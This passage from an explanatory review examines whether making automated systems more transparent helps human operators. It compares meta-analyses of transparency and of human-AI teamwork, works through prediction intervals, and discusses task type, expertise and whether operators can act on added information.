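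Counting successes and failures is also a crude way to combine small studies. Suppose a display improves performance by half a standard deviation, and six laboratories each test it with 20 people per group. Each laboratory has about a one in three chance of getting a statistically significant result. Typically, two would report a benefit and four no effect, so a reviewer would call the evidence mixed even though the display works. A meta-analysis can avoid this mistake because it uses the size of each effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't do one because some papers reported very few statistics.

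### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Researchers attempted two meta-analyses in 2023. Sargent, Walters and Wickens reported benefits, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi did the other for her doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto and described it in a talk, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023).

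| | Sargent, Walters and Wickens | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 81 | 46 eligible, 10 in the pooled analysis of performance |
| What they compared | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | Displays that differ by one type of information |
| Outcomes | Performance, workload, trust, situation awareness | Task performance |
| Conclusion | Transparency brings benefits | No firm conclusion that it improves performance on average |

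Rajabiyazdi started from 660 articles on transparency and 629 more from reference lists, and accepted only randomised experiments. Thirty of the 46 eligible experiments measured task performance, but they varied transparency in so many ways that she questioned whether they were comparable. She therefore grouped them by how many types of information were added to make the display more transparent. The pooled analysis covers ten studies in which the more transparent display added only one type, such as the agent's reasons in addition to its current status.

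For each study she calculated an effect size in standard deviations (Cohen's d), then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. She used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates both the average of the true effects and their spread.

The average effect was not clearly above zero. On her project page, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that the ten studies don't allow the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. They also don't show that it has no effect. TorCHI, which hosted her talk, adds in its announcement that different ways of applying transparency have led to contradictory results, even in similar contexts.

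She also asked what would happen if a designer made a new system more transparent. A confidence interval can't answer this, because it describes the uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting would probably fall. The usual 95% version is

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the average effect, SE is its standard error, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, and t depends on the number of studies. With ten studies, t is about 2.31.

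As an invented example, suppose ten studies give an average effect (M) of 0.30, with a standard error (SE) of 0.15 and a between-study standard deviation (τ) of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.01 to 0.59, so transparency seems to help on average. But √(0.16 + 0.0225) is 0.43, and multiplying by 2.31 gives 0.99, so the prediction interval for a new system runs from −0.69 to 1.29. Transparency would lower performance in roughly one new system in four. More studies would make the average more precise but would not reduce the differences between settings, so the prediction interval would stay wide until someone worked out why the effects differ.

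The two meta-analyses could disagree for several reasons. A pool of 81 studies can detect a modest average benefit that a pool of ten would miss. The meta-analyses also include different kinds of comparisons. Rajabiyazdi's scheme counts adding a first piece of information to a display that had none, but also adding a ninth to one that had eight, which probably helps less. A pool that includes comparisons between a bare display and a full one would tend to show larger effects, but its average is harder to interpret and so harder for a designer to apply.

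At the time of her talk, Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or whether journals had favoured positive results. Such publication bias normally exaggerates benefits, so it probably does not explain why she found none. A more serious limitation is that ten studies are too few to show where transparency works. When she sorted them into three levels of participants' skill, eight fell into one level and one into each of the others.

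The two results are compatible if transparency often helps but the size of the benefit varies greatly between systems. Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". Taken literally, this seems right. Even if displays have helped elsewhere, a designer can't assume that a new one will and has to test it.

### When people and AI work together

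Much more research has tested whether people and AI perform better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the average experiment, then, leaving the task to the better of the two would have improved the results, at least on the measures the researchers chose.

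The combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The table shows two tasks from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, followed by the 2024 unmanned-vehicle experiment from Western Australia.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
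| Classify bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Choose a vehicle, low transparency | about 83% | 75% | about 83% |
| Choose a vehicle, high transparency | about 83% | 75% | about 87% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The students choosing vehicles were better than their agent, but working with it improved on what either did alone only when the display was transparent. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, the laboratory results may not apply when an agent is much better than its operator, as many now are at some tasks. The agent's reasons may not be enough for the operator to find its mistakes.

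Across the 106 experiments, neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, so the results give no direct support to transparency. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers spend less effort on both and more on dividing the work between people and AI.

This is weaker evidence against transparency than it looks. The analysis mostly compares experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It treats all explanations alike, although a list of the agent's inputs that an operator can check is very different from a map of highlighted pixels. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The findings therefore apply to agents that make proposals, and hardly at all to agents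 that someone supervises while they run.

A newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, did find that people gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). It covers experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison.

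Vaccaro and colleagues report a link between explanations and the gain that people working with an AI make over people working alone, but not between explanations and beating the better of the person or the AI alone. The link they report doesn't show that explanations helped people to catch errors. Suppose a person working alone gets 60% of the answers right and the AI gets 80%. Anything that persuades her to follow the AI more often will raise her score towards 80%, including a message with no useful information. The combination would have to score above 80% to show that explanations improve her judgement.

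The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Errors by the agents may have affected the results, although a second AI agent from a different model family mostly agreed with the first.

### Which conditions matter

Much of the disagreement between the results of transparency experiments seems to come from differences in the operator's task, her expertise, whether the added information replaces something she already had to read or gives her more to read, and whether she can act on it. These factors tend to vary together, so existing reviews can't separate their effects.

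The effect of the task is the easiest to see in the reviews, since results are clearer when a system proposes actions than when an operator monitors it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, examined seven factors that might affect situation awareness in general and also found the strongest association with the type of task. Situation awareness was only moderately associated with performance, so a display that improves an operator's awareness may improve her performance less.

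But "task type" covers several differences, such as whether the operator knows when a decision is due and whether she can say no. A designer can't tell from the label alone which of them matters most.

There is only poor evidence that operators' expertise affects how much transparency helps them, although it ought to. Licensed nuclear operators produced some of the best and some of the worst results in the systematic review, so their expertise can't explain the difference. Other abilities may matter more. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), an experiment, transparency helped only people with better control of their attention to use automation more accurately. If other studies confirm this, an average for a whole group could hide a benefit that only some operators get.

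The spoken causes and separate screens in the nuclear experiments suggest that whether information replaces reading or adds to it explains more of the results. Van de Merwe and colleagues likewise advise designers to consider how well new information fits into the displays operators already use.

The same distinction may explain why more disclosure sometimes makes things worse. Only one of the five experiments in Bhaskara's review measured situation awareness. Awareness improved when the robot showed its reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty. Yet statements of uncertainty helped people in Mercado's experiment, who had to accept or reject plans. The people watching the robot had nothing to decide, so the extra symbols only gave them more to read.

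This points to the last factor, whether the operator can act on what she learns, which the experiment with Army aviators also suggested. This factor may explain much of why task type matters.

The last two factors, whether operators can act on the information and whether it saves them from searching, sometimes favour different designs. If an autopilot takes over the radio without asking, the pilot can't act on an explanation, but a few spoken words might still save him from searching for the reason. If only the ability to act matters, those words should be useless to him. Experimenters could separate the two effects by giving pilots the same explanation either in speech or on a separate panel, and letting only half of them refuse the handoff.
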